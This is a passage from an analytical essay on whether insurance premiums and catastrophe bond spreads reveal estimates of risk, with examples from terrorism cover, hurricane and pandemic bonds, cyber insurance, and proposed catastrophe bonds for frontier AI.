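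Differences between customers are more informative. Some businesses buy terrorism-only policies, often because they have an exposed building or because their ordinary insurer charges too much for the cover. Large insurers charged them 484 dollars per million under the programme, 24 times the price inside an ordinary policy. Places of worship paid 3.6 percent of their premiums for terrorism cover, against 2.2 percent for customers overall, counting the policies with no charge. In workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, the terrorism charge ranged from 0.3 percent of the premium in Vermont to 19 percent in the District of Columbia. These differences match expectations about where terrorists are likely to strike and how many people they could hurt there, but they are evidence only about relative risk, as in the liability market of the 1980s.

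Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, earned 71 percent of the premiums for separate terrorism policies under the programme in 2025. A company that buys from its own captive is in effect paying itself, so the price is not an independent estimate of the risk.

The best test of the backstop's effect would be to compare prices for the same cover with and without it. Some separate terrorism policies fall outside the programme, so insurers pay those claims without government help. In 2025, large insurers charged an average of 41,629 dollars for such a policy and 18,025 dollars for one inside the programme. The gap is consistent with free public reinsurance holding prices down. But the Treasury does not collect the limits of the policies outside the programme, so they may cost more because they provide more cover.

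Workers' compensation provides more direct evidence. State laws forbid insurers to exclude terrorism from it, and the policies have no overall limit. The industry bodies that calculate expected costs use terrorism models and take the federal programme into account. The Federal Insurance Office concludes that rates would probably be higher without the programme.

### Schemes that charge in advance

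Britain makes insurers pay in advance for public support in case of an attack. After the Irish Republican Army bombed the City of London in 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain as well, and in 1993 insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer. Member insurers pay Pool Re premiums for reinsurance, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for a guarantee in case its own money runs out.

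Such a charge can put the missing part of the loss back into the price. In the earlier example, the American government would pay 4 billion dollars after the larger attack, which has a 0.1 percent chance. If a pool took over that share and charged its expected cost, the insurer would pay the pool 4 million dollars a year, bringing the insurer's total cost back to 16 million. If the danger tripled and the pool raised its charge to match, the total would reach 28 million, the same as without a backstop.

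The result depends on whether the pool notices the change. A pool with a government guarantee and no real competitor can keep its charges the same for years, and those charges reflect its judgement more than the market's. According to Trout, French regulators set the rates nationally, so premiums there reveal little about what insurers believe.

Pool Re does get some outside prices, because it passes part of its risk to private reinsurers and investors. It has bought nearly 3 billion pounds of protection this way, including 100 million pounds from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs. These reinsurers and investors risk their own money without a public guarantee. Private reinsurers also take on American terrorism risk, and the federal programme does not cover them directly. But many have sold terrorism cover in contracts written mainly for natural catastrophes,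 which makes it hard to isolate a price for terrorism.

### Would there be a price without the backstop?

Defenders of the American programme argue that a muted price is better than none. The share of policies that included terrorism cover rose from 27 percent in 2003, the programme's first full year, to about 60 percent by 2006. When the Act briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, describes terrorism cover as "effectively unavailable" as a result.

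The Treasury accepts this argument, and nearly everyone who sent it comments agreed. But most of them were insurers, reinsurers, brokers and large policyholders, who benefit from reinsurance that costs nothing in advance. The lapse is also weaker evidence than it seems, because insurers expected Congress to act and had little reason to develop a price for cover they might sell for only a few weeks. Some insurers already sell terrorism cover without the backstop, and in 2025 they earned about 212 million dollars from 3,865 separate policies outside the programme. If the backstop ended, private insurers would probably still cover bombings of ordinary buildings, but at higher prices and with much less capacity. There might well be no market for cover against a nuclear or biological attack.

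The programme has also made insurers think through particular attacks. The Ashburn scenario combined physical damage to data centres with the failure of cloud services that depend on them. Insurers put their losses at 14.6 billion dollars, and the government would have paid 4.8 billion. Cyber policies accounted for 12.9 billion of the losses, so an underwriter who considered only the buildings would have missed almost nine tenths of the total. But insurers in the exercise assume that the attack happens, so it improves their estimates of the damage but not of the attack's probability.

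### Known and unimagined dangers

Drawing on terrorism, nuclear power, cyberattacks and pandemics, Trout argues that insurers competently price "known unknowns", which are risks they recognize but cannot measure well. He argues that they fail "ruinously" with "unknown unknowns", which they have not considered. If he is right, insurers might price frontier AI risk reasonably well, because people have already described many of the possible disasters.

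COVID-19 is his most persuasive case, because one event struck both kinds of insurer. Life insurers had modelled pandemics for years and came through fairly well. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. But the distinction is not clear-cut, because many of the business-interruption insurers had considered pandemics and thought their policies excluded them, until courts ruled otherwise.

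Trout classes the 2001 attacks as an unimagined danger, but insurers knew that terrorists attacked buildings and had paid claims for such attacks before. They had failed to imagine the scale. Almost any disastrous loss can count as unimagined if one describes it in enough detail afterwards. Trout also attributes the surge in cyber claims in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which makes it part of insurers' record on unforeseen risks rather than known ones. To test the claim properly, someone would have to classify risks as known or unforeseen before the losses occurred.

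Asbestos is more direct evidence against it. Richard Outhwaite had ample warning of asbestos claims when he took over old liabilities at Lloyd's, but he still charged far too little.

The evidence for success is also weaker than it looks. Trout cites a 1981 study of nuclear power that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years. A 1992 review of actual events found this figure more accurate than the Reactor Safety Study's. But the figure is only an upper bound on the accident rate insurers expected, because much of the premium could have been loading. American reactors have also run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt, whereas a rate of 1 in 400 would have produced about ten. Safer operation may explain part of the difference.

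Elsewhere, Trout relies mainly on loss ratios, which divide the claims insurers pay by the premiums they earn. He treats a ratio above 90 percent as a sign of underpricing or unexpected claims, and one below 40 percent as a possible sign of overpricing. This works for frequent losses, but one year's ratio can't show whether a terrorism premium was right. Terrorism insurers have earned an average of about 2.8 billion dollars a year in premiums since 2003. Their loss ratio is close to zero in a year without a major attack, and a repeat of the 2001 attacks would push it above 2,000 percent before any federal payment.

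Trout acknowledges that policy limits and exclusions have protected nuclear and cyber insurers from the most extreme losses, so their record mostly concerns the part of each risk they agreed to bear. He also reports that underwriters now have commercial models of terrorism, which they regard as very uncertain but better than nothing. In 2000, despite the 1993 bombing, they were still including terrorism cover without charging for it.

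## Catastrophe bonds and the price of remote losses

Someone who sees the premium for a reactor or an office tower has to guess how much of it the insurer expects to pay out. Catastrophe bonds require less guesswork, because the seller gives investors a specialist firm's estimate of the expected loss before they settle the price. Anyone can then compare the price with that estimate.

An insurer that wants protection, called the sponsor, arranges for a separate company to sell the bonds. Investors pay the company up front, and it keeps their money in safe assets such as Treasury bills. While the bond runs, often for three years, investors earn the interest on those assets plus a spread, which the sponsor pays. If a defined disaster happens, the company hands some or all of the money to the sponsor and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back at the end. The spread is in effect a rate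 on line, since the investors' principal is also the most the bond can pay. Because the company already holds the principal, the investors cannot be judgment-proof for losses up to that amount.

A catastrophe bond's trigger defines which disasters count. Artemis, a trade news service, reports in its *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) that 81 percent of the money raised that quarter went into bonds triggered by the sponsor's own losses. Another 15 percent went into bonds triggered by insurance industry losses, and about 3 percent into bonds triggered by physical measurements. Investors had 65.6 billion dollars in catastrophe bonds at the end of June, nearly all of it exposed to storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters.

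### Nine times the expected loss

USAA, which insures American military officers and their families, lost 620 million dollars to Hurricane Andrew in 1992. In 1997 it bought protection against a still larger storm from bond investors. *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1999) describes the deal, in which investors put up 400 million dollars to cover 80 percent of USAA's losses between 1 billion and 1.5 billion dollars from a single event. The modelling firm Applied Insurance Research (AIR) simulated storms striking the homes and cars that USAA insured. It estimated a 0.97 percent yearly chance that losses would reach 1 billion dollars and a 0.39 percent chance that they would reach 1.5 billion, for an expected loss of 0.63 percent of the principal.

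Investors received a spread of 5.76 percent for taking the risk, or 9.1 times the expected loss. They wanted to buy about three times as many bonds as USAA was selling. Within days the spread on the resale market had fallen by roughly a fifth, to around 4.5 percent, with no news about hurricanes to explain the drop.

The modelled loss also changed. For USAA's nearly identical bonds of 1998 and 1999, it fell to 0.52 and then 0.44 percent. USAA was insuring slightly more property by then and building costs had risen, so the estimate would have gone up if AIR had kept its 1997 model. It fell because AIR had changed how it simulated storm paths, wind speeds and damage. Froot wondered whether the firm would have made the same revisions if a major hurricane had struck in the meantime.

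Investors demanded nine times the expected loss, though in theory competition should push the spread close to it. Hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, so an investor with a varied portfolio should hardly mind a small exposure to them. In *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, a later version of the study, Froot (2001) considered eight explanations for the gap and favoured two: the difficulty of raising new capital for this business and the market power of the big reinsurers.

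In 1996, California was about to sell an earthquake bond when National Indemnity, a reinsurer owned by Berkshire Hathaway, offered to take the risk for less than the bond would have cost. It still charged 6.3 times the expected loss. When the market reopened, Berkshire's value rose by almost 300 million dollars more than general share price movements would explain, so its shareholders apparently thought the price was very favorable to Berkshire.

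Investors might also have thought AIR's estimate was too low. If they believed the expected loss was 2 percent, they were charging about three times what they expected to lose. Froot acknowledged that all the models might share a bias, but found it hard to see why investors would think they knew more about hurricanes than the specialists did. I find that persuasive for hurricanes. But if investors take their probabilities from the modelling firm, the independent estimate of the danger is the firm's, and the price mostly adds information about investors.

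### The same risk at different prices

The published ratios are a cleaner test of what moves a price than anything in the liability crisis. Froot (2007) compared reinsurance prices before and after hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma struck the United States in 2005, holding the modelled expected loss constant.

| Cover, by size of loss at which it starts | Modelled expected loss | Price divided by expected loss, 2005 | Price divided by expected loss, 2006 |
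|---|---|---|---|
| US hurricane, 50 billion dollars | 2.5% | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| US hurricane, 30 billion dollars | 4.9% | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| US earthquake, 20 billion dollars | 3.2% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| US earthquake, 15 billion dollars | 4.3% | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Earthquake cover doubled in price after the three hurricanes, even though they were no evidence about earthquakes. The capital-shortage explanation predicts this. Hurricane cover rose by a factor of four or five. New beliefs about hurricanes may explain part of the difference between the two increases, but not necessarily all of it. An investment manager's estimate, reported by Artemis, puts hurricane risk at about three quarters of the catastrophe bond market's exposure, so a shortage of capital should raise the price of hurricane cover most. Tomunen (2021) notes that most catastrophe bonds are held by funds that specialise in them, and such a fund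 cares whether a new bond would fail in the same storm as the rest of its portfolio.

Prices then drift down again in quiet years. Such a fall is hard to explain as learning, as Froot pointed out about the late 1990s. If experts think a disaster happens once in a century, three years without one should barely change their minds. But the average ratio for new bonds fell from 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2.29 in the same quarter of 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) attributes the earlier peak to Hurricane Ian, after which investors demanded considerably more to hold bonds exposed to such storms. Evans (2026) reports in *Catastrophe bond soft market not yet at 2017 levels* that the consultancy Lane Financial thinks the soft market could last another year, though ratios are not yet as low as in 2017.

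The average spread in the second quarter of 2026 was 6.63 percent. Dividing that by the 2023 ratio of spread to expected loss gives an expected loss of 1.4 percent, but the modeled figure was 2.9 percent. A long-run average ratio would have given a closer estimate in this case. StrategicRisk's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss* reports on a World Bank study by Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul, which covered about 250 bonds. Dividing by the study's ratio of 2.69 gives 2.5 percent. In the summer of 2023, however, the same method would have overstated the expected loss by 80 percent.

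Short-term price movements can also be misleading. Lane (2026), in *Good News, Bad News and Old News*, reports that the average yield on outstanding bonds rose from 5.14 to 5.98 percent in the first quarter of the year, while their expected loss rose only from 2.39 to 2.45 percent. Some movements do follow the risk. Spreads fell by 9.5 percent in September 2026, which Evans (2026), in *Cat bond risk spreads fall 9.5% in September*, links to the hurricane season. Each week of the season that passes without a storm leaves less risk in the bond, so traders accept a lower spread. But traders know this from the calendar, so an outsider learns nothing more from the price than from the calendar.

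### When the disaster is very unlikely

The ratio also depends on how remote the loss is. Mangrove, a new Florida home insurer, sold four bonds together in 2026, so comparing them avoids most differences in timing and sponsor. Artemis' *Mangrove secures upsized $111m of reinsurance from debut Buttonwood Re cat bond* gives their terms.

| Class | Modelled expected loss | Spread | Spread divided by expected loss |
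|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.59% | 8.0% | 3.1 |
| B | 1.71% | 6.5% | 3.8 |
| A | 1.10% | 5.0% | 4.5 |
| D | 0.13% | 6.0% | 46 |

Class D had an eighth of class A's modelled loss but a higher price. The two are not strictly comparable, because class D covers total losses from all storms in a year, while the other classes cover one storm at a time. Investors may have trusted the model less for that kind of cover. Still, ranking the four classes by price would have made class D look riskier than class A, even though class D had the lowest modelled loss of the four.

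Lane proposed a formula for this pattern in 2000, fitted to bonds from the late 1990s. If *P* is the yearly chance of any loss and *S* is the average share of the principal lost when a loss occurs, then

$$
\text{spread} = PS + 0.55\,P^{0.49}\,S^{0.57} .
$$

The first term is the expected loss, and the second is the margin, which varies roughly with the square root of the probability. A disaster a hundred times less likely therefore has a margin only about ten times smaller. If any loss takes the whole principal, the formula gives a spread of 6.8 percent for a chance of 1 in 100, and 0.6 percent for a chance of 1 in 10,000. The ratio of spread to expected loss rises from about 7 to about 60.

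Alexander Braun's 2016 study of newly issued catastrophe bonds found that the spread depended most on expected loss, but also on the region covered, the sponsor, the reinsurance cycle and the yields on ordinary corporate bonds of similar quality.

On Lane's curve, the price would keep falling as the danger fell, but investors have little reason to buy at 0.6 percent. They have to read the documents and assess the model however remote the disaster is, and they could put the same money into a bond that pays more. The lowest spread on any bond sold in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.95 percent. That doesn't prove that spreads have a floor, since few sponsors offer bonds that cover disasters remote enough to test this. Only 6 percent of that quarter's issuance had a modelled loss below 1 percent a year.

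Suppose investors want three times the expected loss but never accept less than 2 percent, and that any loss takes the whole layer. With *p* as the yearly chance of a loss,

$$
\text{rate on line} = \max(2\%,\; 3p) .
$$

| Yearly chance of loss | Three times expected loss | Price | Price if the danger doubles | Price if the danger grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 3% | 6% | 30% |
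| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The price of the remote layer stays at 2 percent until the chance of a loss has risen 67-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 150. An outsider who saw the 2 percent could conclude only that investors put the chance at 1 in 150 or lower, and couldn't tell whether they thought it was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Inferring the chance of a reactor disaster from a premium had a related weakness, because the premium didn't reflect losses above the policy's limit. The remote layer covers the whole loss, but its price still carries almost no information about the chance of that loss.

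A high price for a remote layer might also reflect a sensible belief. An investor whose model gives 1 in 10,000 might think there is a 2 percent chance that the modellers have missed something important and that the true figure is 1 in 20. The investor's own expected loss is then

$$
0.98 \times 0.0001 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0011 ,
$$

or eleven times the modelled one. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The price can't distinguish this investor from one who trusts the model completely and simply insists on a minimum return.

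### Paying for vague probabilities

Experiments can separate the two, because the researcher chooses what to tell the insurer. In a survey published in 1993, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros asked underwriters to price earthquake cover. Some versions gave an exact probability and an exact loss, while others left one or both uncertain. When both were uncertain, underwriters quoted 1.43 to 1.77 times the premium they quoted when both were exact.

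That surcharge is substantial but small compared with the ratios on remote bonds. It would raise the average ratio of 2.29 to about 4 at most. But the survey used yearly chances of 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, and nobody's money was at stake, so it can't show how an underwriter would treat a vague estimate of 1 in 10,000.

The source of the vagueness also seems to affect the price. In 2011, Laure Cabantous, Denis Hilton, Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan reported an experiment in which American insurers priced risks when experts agreed on a range of probabilities and when groups of experts gave precise figures that conflicted. The insurers charged more in both situations than for a known probability. For floods and hurricanes they tended to charge most when the experts conflicted, but for house fires they charged less for conflict than for a shared range. The dispute between Fouchier and his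 critics over influenza research was a conflict of this kind, and so is much of the disagreement about frontier AI. An insurer quoting on either might charge extra because the experts disagree, regardless of who is right.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017, the World Bank sold 320 million dollars of bonds to raise emergency money for poor countries in a pandemic. AIR supplied the risk model. Investors in the safer of the two classes put up 225 million dollars and earned 6.5 percent a year above a benchmark interest rate. They were exposed mainly to pandemic influenza and could lose only a sixth of their money to a coronavirus. Investors in the riskier class put up 95 million dollars and earned 11.1 percent a year above the benchmark, but they could lose everything to a coronavirus, Ebola or several other diseases.

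The bonds would pay out only if an outbreak caused a minimum number of confirmed deaths, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases were still growing. No payment could come until 12 weeks after the outbreak began. The Ebola epidemic that started in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing for it because too few people died outside the country. Investors were pricing the chance that an epidemic would meet those conditions before the bonds matured in July 2020, not the chance of a deadly epidemic.

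COVID-19 met the bonds' payout conditions at the end of March 2020. Investors in the riskier class lost all their principal, and those in the safer class lost a sixth. The bonds and some related contracts released about 196 million dollars, but by then the virus had reached most of the world.

One payout is only weak evidence that investors had been paid too little, or that the price had been a warning. At 11.1 percent, an investor would lose money on average if total losses came more often than about once in nine years. Suppose one person put the yearly chance of a payout at 10 percent and another put it at 2 percent. Over three years, the chance of a payout is 27 percent on the higher estimate and 6 percent on the lower. An observer who had given the two estimates equal odds should put about 82 percent on the higher one after a payout. If the estimates had been 10 and 8 percent, the observer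 would have ended at only about 55 percent, but judging whether a price was right requires distinguishing between estimates that close. Three years without a payout would have moved the observer choosing between 10 and 2 percent only from 50 to 44 percent on the higher estimate.

### Bonds for cyberattacks

A fault in widely used software can hit thousands of companies on several continents within hours, so hurricanes and viruses are poor models for it. The nearest traded price for such losses comes from cyber catastrophe bonds. Beazley, a London insurer, sold the first in January 2023, in a private $45 million deal that protected it if a single cyber event cost it more than $300 million. Several larger bonds followed at the end of that year, with spreads from a little under 10 percent to about 13 percent.

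These prices are high, but the history of USAA's bond is a reason to interpret them cautiously. A spread of 10 percent implies an expected loss of 4.4 percent at the average ratio of spread to expected loss in mid-2026, but only 1.1 percent at the ratio of 9.1 that investors demanded when hurricane bonds were new. A cyber bond from 2023 is arguably closer to the second case, since the product was new and its models had little history behind them.

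The market for cyber catastrophe bonds is still thin. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these bonds provide about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, and attributes the small share to the cost of posting the full limit in advance. In the first half of 2026, sponsors sold almost 18 billion dollars of bonds, of which 385 million were in the category that includes cyber and terrorism, all sold in the first quarter. A few specialist funds can set the price in a market this small, so a change in one fund's willingness to buy could be mistaken for a change in the risk.

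### A catastrophe bond for AI

In January, Reti and Weil (2026) proposed in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that frontier developers sponsor their own catastrophe bonds. Daniel Reti runs a startup that quantifies AI risk, and Gabriel Weil is the law professor who wants cover to be compulsory. They argue that ordinary insurers lack both the loss records to price an AI catastrophe and the capital to pay for one, whereas hedge funds and specialist bond funds are used to remote risks. Developers might buy the protection voluntarily because of the lawsuits they already face, or regulators could require it for a licence.

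Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on a new Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. Reti and Weil suggest that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year. If that came to 10 to 14 percent of the principal, investors would put up $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

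Reti and Weil get 10 to 14 percent by assuming an expected loss of 2 percent a year and adding a margin of four to six times the expected loss. They cite data from Artemis showing that investors have historically received two to five times the expected loss. But Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* divides the whole spread by the expected loss, so its multiple already includes the expected loss. Reti and Weil add it again, which makes their coupon five to seven times the expected loss. That may be a fair price for something so new, and it is below what USAA paid in 1997. The 2 percent assumption is weaker than the multiple because no model or record supports it.

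They hope that the price would signal how risky each developer is. Investors could compare yields across developers, and if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Comparing developers seems the more promising idea, although the surcharge complicates it. If the contract ties part of the coupon to the index, that part only reflects the index, which anyone could read directly. Only the rest of the coupon, or the price at which investors later resold the bonds, would reflect their own judgement.

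A failed sale would be much harder to interpret. USAA first tried to sell its hurricane bond in 1996, but the deal fell through for that season. Froot reports that few investors understood the product, rating agencies had no criteria for it, and regulators had to be satisfied that the buyers were not selling insurance without a licence. None of these obstacles reflected a change in hurricane risk, and an AI bond would face all of them and one more, which Reti and Weil recognise. A disaster bad enough to trigger the bond would probably also bring down the shares of AI companies, so investors would lose on both. They would want extra compensation for that risk or have to offset it by betting against technology shares, and either would raise the price for a given level of danger.

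The trigger is probably the hardest part to design. A court award is accurate but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment, provided somebody could specify which events count. A threshold for AI-related losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about which developer was to blame, but it makes each developer's bond depend on its competitors' conduct. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for instance by moving money into escrow after a specified technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

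A reader's comment under the article calls the triggers "a little hand wavy" and lists cases that any definition would have to settle. An AI system might hold resources through an account in a human's name. Systems from several developers might act together, or a person might use a weapon that an AI system had helped to obtain. Another reader objects that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts or industry to measure anything. That is true, and it is a reason not to use the bond's price to judge extinction risk, but the bond could still pay for smaller disasters. The Ebola epidemic is the more practical warning. If the drafters leave out the hard cases, the price will fall even though the AI systems are just as dangerous.

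Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds could provide a price for AI catastrophes without much other work, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do and somebody would still have to carry out a costly assessment before a bond could be sold. Weil contributed to their report, though it states that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Trout and colleagues also call on modelling firms to develop formal AI catastrophe scenarios and models of how losses could accumulate, the equivalent of what AIR gave USAA's investors in 1997. Until such models exist, investors would have to start from a number like Reti and Weil's 2 percent or from whatever developers chose to show them.

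Resale prices might be useful sooner than the initial price. If an AI bond lost a tenth of its value on the day of a serious incident while hurricane and cyber bonds held steady, traders would have changed their minds about AI, or about how a court would read the trigger. A general shortage of capital would have lowered the other bonds' prices too. The movement would have to be large to stand out, given that USAA's spread fell by a fifth in a few days without any news.

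## Cyber insurance: pricing from what the customer reports

A cyber insurer gets much of its information about a company's risk from a form the company fills out, whereas investors in a hurricane bond get an outside firm's estimate. In other respects, cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent for insuring frontier AI, because software risks can change within months and one fault can affect thousands of customers at once. The market is also large enough to have a record. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) cites a forecast of $16.6 billion in worldwide premiums for 2026.

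### From questionnaire to premium

An applicant first fills in a long questionnaire about whether it encrypts its data, how quickly it fixes known software flaws, and whether it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Many insurers also scan the applicant's systems from the internet, looking for exposed servers and outdated software. The applicant's broker takes the results to several insurers and negotiates price and terms.

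The underwriter usually starts from a base rate that depends on the company's revenue and adjusts it for the sector, the limit and the deductible. In simplified form,

$$
\text{premium} = B(\text{revenue}) \times f_{\text{sector}} \times f_{\text{limit}} \times f_{\text{security}} .
$$

Suppose the base rate for a hospital group is 20,000 dollars, the sector factor is 1.5 and the limit factor is 1.4. Multiplying these gives 42,000 dollars before any adjustment for security. If the security factor ranges from 0.9 for the best answers to 1.1 for the worst, the premium ranges from 37,800 to 46,200 dollars. An applicant with the worst answers pays 22 percent more than one with the best, even if it is five times as likely to be hacked.

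American insurers have to file their pricing formulas with state regulators for some kinds of policy, so researchers can read them. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) used these filings to study what the policies covered, what the questionnaires asked and how insurers calculated premiums. An earlier version drew on more than 100 policies. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2017) reproduced in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, many insurers charged a flat rate based on a single expected loss. Others adjusted for revenue or assets, industry, coverage limit and deductible. Only the more sophisticated formulas used the applicant's answers about security. Some insurers had so little claims data that they borrowed base rates from competitors or from other kinds of insurance, so several quotes might amount to a single estimate.

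The filings cover only part of the market, because insurers that sell through the surplus lines market, which handles unusual or difficult risks, do not have to file their rates. Insurers that do file wrote only 28 percent of American cyber premiums in 2025, according to National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) figures reported in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). Underwriters of large surplus lines policies may examine security more closely than the formulas suggest, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

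Security seems to affect prices even less in policies for individuals. In *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, Jain, Hrle and Woods examined 50 American and British home and cyber policies. The median cyber policy cost 99 dollars a year, and prices varied mainly with the coverage limit. They found no evidence of discounts for antivirus software or multi-factor authentication. At that price an insurer can hardly afford to check whether a customer has either.

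### Are crude prices good enough?

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to grow the cyber insurance market. It hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which safeguards worked and reward customers who adopted them. Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who has written a history of cyber insurance, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that this never happened, and that the same will be true of AI liability insurance.

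They trace the failure partly to missing data. Companies had to report thefts of personal information but could usually keep other attacks quiet. Attackers also changed their methods, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's. Questionnaires miss details too. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication and still have a few old accounts without it. Technical inspections would find more, but they cost money. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments light. An insurer that insists on a thorough inspection may lose the customer to one that doesn't.

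Most cyber insurers have therefore set prices by revenue and sector. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that such measures may be enough to keep insurers solvent, which weakens the case for reading premiums as risk estimates. An insurer has its own money at risk, but it can do well without knowing which customers are dangerous. It loses money if its prices are too low on average. If it covers 10,000 companies and charges the careful ones too much and the careless ones too little, the errors can cancel out, as long as the careful ones don't leave.

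Lawyers make the data worse. After an attack, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the victims could use the record in court. Insurers then can't learn from their own claims which safeguards work. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees that this happens and describes cases in which lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the attacked company. Withholding this information can make sense for a liability insurer, because what it pays depends on what can be proved in court.

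Trout otherwise disputes their pessimism. He argues that crude prices still limit how much risky activity a company undertakes. If the premium rises with revenue or the scale of deployment, a company that doubles its activity pays more, even if the insurer can't judge how careful it is. He also points out that insurers have come to require certain safeguards before they sell a policy, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects intrusions on individual computers. Some insurers now scan customers' systems throughout the year, sometimes with help from cloud providers that can see how those systems are set up. He expects AI to be easier to test in some respects than nuclear power was, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply.

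His reply is a good defence of insurance as a way to make companies safer, but a weaker defence of the premium as a source of information. If the premium follows revenue, an outsider learns about revenue from it, which is already in the company's accounts. The premium could also mislead, because a developer might run its most dangerous model internally for months without earning anything from it. Required safeguards are more informative, because a company that buys cover has at least persuaded an insurer that it has them. But if every insured company must meet the same standard, their premiums will differ less. A list of the companies that insurers had refused would then be the useful evidence, but insurers don't publish one.

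Pricing might be better for frontier developers, because an insurer with only five customers can't rely on errors cancelling out and has more money to spend on assessing each one. A 50,000-dollar security inspection makes no sense for the hospital group paying 42,000, but if a developer paid the 10 million dollars a year that Reti and Weil imagine, an insurer could spend a million on testing and still have most of the premium left. Whether it would do so probably depends on whether a competitor offered to skip the tests.

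CSIS, a Washington research institute, is less hopeful. Its report *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop a way to verify customers' safeguards. Trout's examples of continuous scanning suggest that this is changing. In September, *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that underwriters were asking for documented evidence of improvements as well as questionnaires. But two months later, *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* (Sanjose, 2026) warned that a change in how ransomware gets into systems had put some customers' cover at risk.

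### When the answers are false

American law generally protects an insurer that relies on an applicant's answers by letting it rescind the policy (treat it as though it had never existed) if the applicant misstated something material. A fact is material if knowing it would have changed the price or the insurer's decision to sell the policy. The rules vary by state, and in many states the insurer can rescind even if the applicant did not intend to deceive.

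Travelers, a large American insurer, used this rule in 2022 against International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack that May, Travelers investigated and concluded that the company used it only to protect its firewall, not its servers. Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy. The two sides agreed to rescind it in August, so no court decided whether the answers had been false or merely careless.

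The premium in that case was the price of insuring the company described on the form. Nobody compared the description with the real company until after the attack. The threat of rescission is supposed to prevent this, and a simple calculation shows when it can. Let *s* be the premium an applicant saves by lying, *p* the yearly chance of a claim, *d* the chance that the insurer discovers the lie after a claim, and *C* the size of the claim. Ignoring any refund of the premium, a purely self-interested applicant tells the truth if

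$$
p\,d\,C > s .
$$

Suppose the lie saves 20,000 dollars and the insurer would discover it four times in five.

| Yearly chance of a claim | Size of the claim (dollars) | Average yearly cost of lying (dollars) | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 million | 40,000 | No |
| 1% | 1 million | 8,000 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 8,000 | Yes |

Rescission therefore deters misreporting best when losses are frequent. An applicant insuring against a rare disaster will probably never make a claim, so the insurer will probably never investigate. A company that the disaster would bankrupt anyway has even less to fear from losing its cover.

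The question must also have a definite answer that the applicant knows and an investigator can check later. "Do all administrators use multi-factor authentication?" meets this requirement, but "Do you patch your software regularly?" is vague enough to invite a dispute after the loss. Whether a model would try to deceive its developers is an even harder question, because developers may not know the answer and could get it wrong without lying.

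An insurer that can rescind a policy after a claim has less reason to check the customer's answers beforehand, when its findings could still affect the price. Rescinding a liability policy can also hurt victims who had no part in the application, because they then have to collect from the insured company, which may be unable to pay.

In English law, the Insurance Act 2015 lets an insurer reduce a claim in proportion to the underpaid premium if the business misstated something, without being deliberate or reckless, and the insurer would otherwise have charged more. A company that paid 40,000 dollars when it should have paid 60,000 would receive two thirds of its claim. The insurer has to show what it would have charged, so these disputes could reveal how much more an underwriter charges when a safeguard is missing. But that evidence arrives only after a loss, and most disputes settle in private.

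### One fault, thousands of claims

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the cost at roughly 10 billion dollars. The drug company Merck claimed about 1.4 billion of losses, mostly under property policies that covered damage from almost any cause. Its insurers had not set a price for such an attack, so this was silent cover, like the terrorism cover that American insurers included without charge before 2001.

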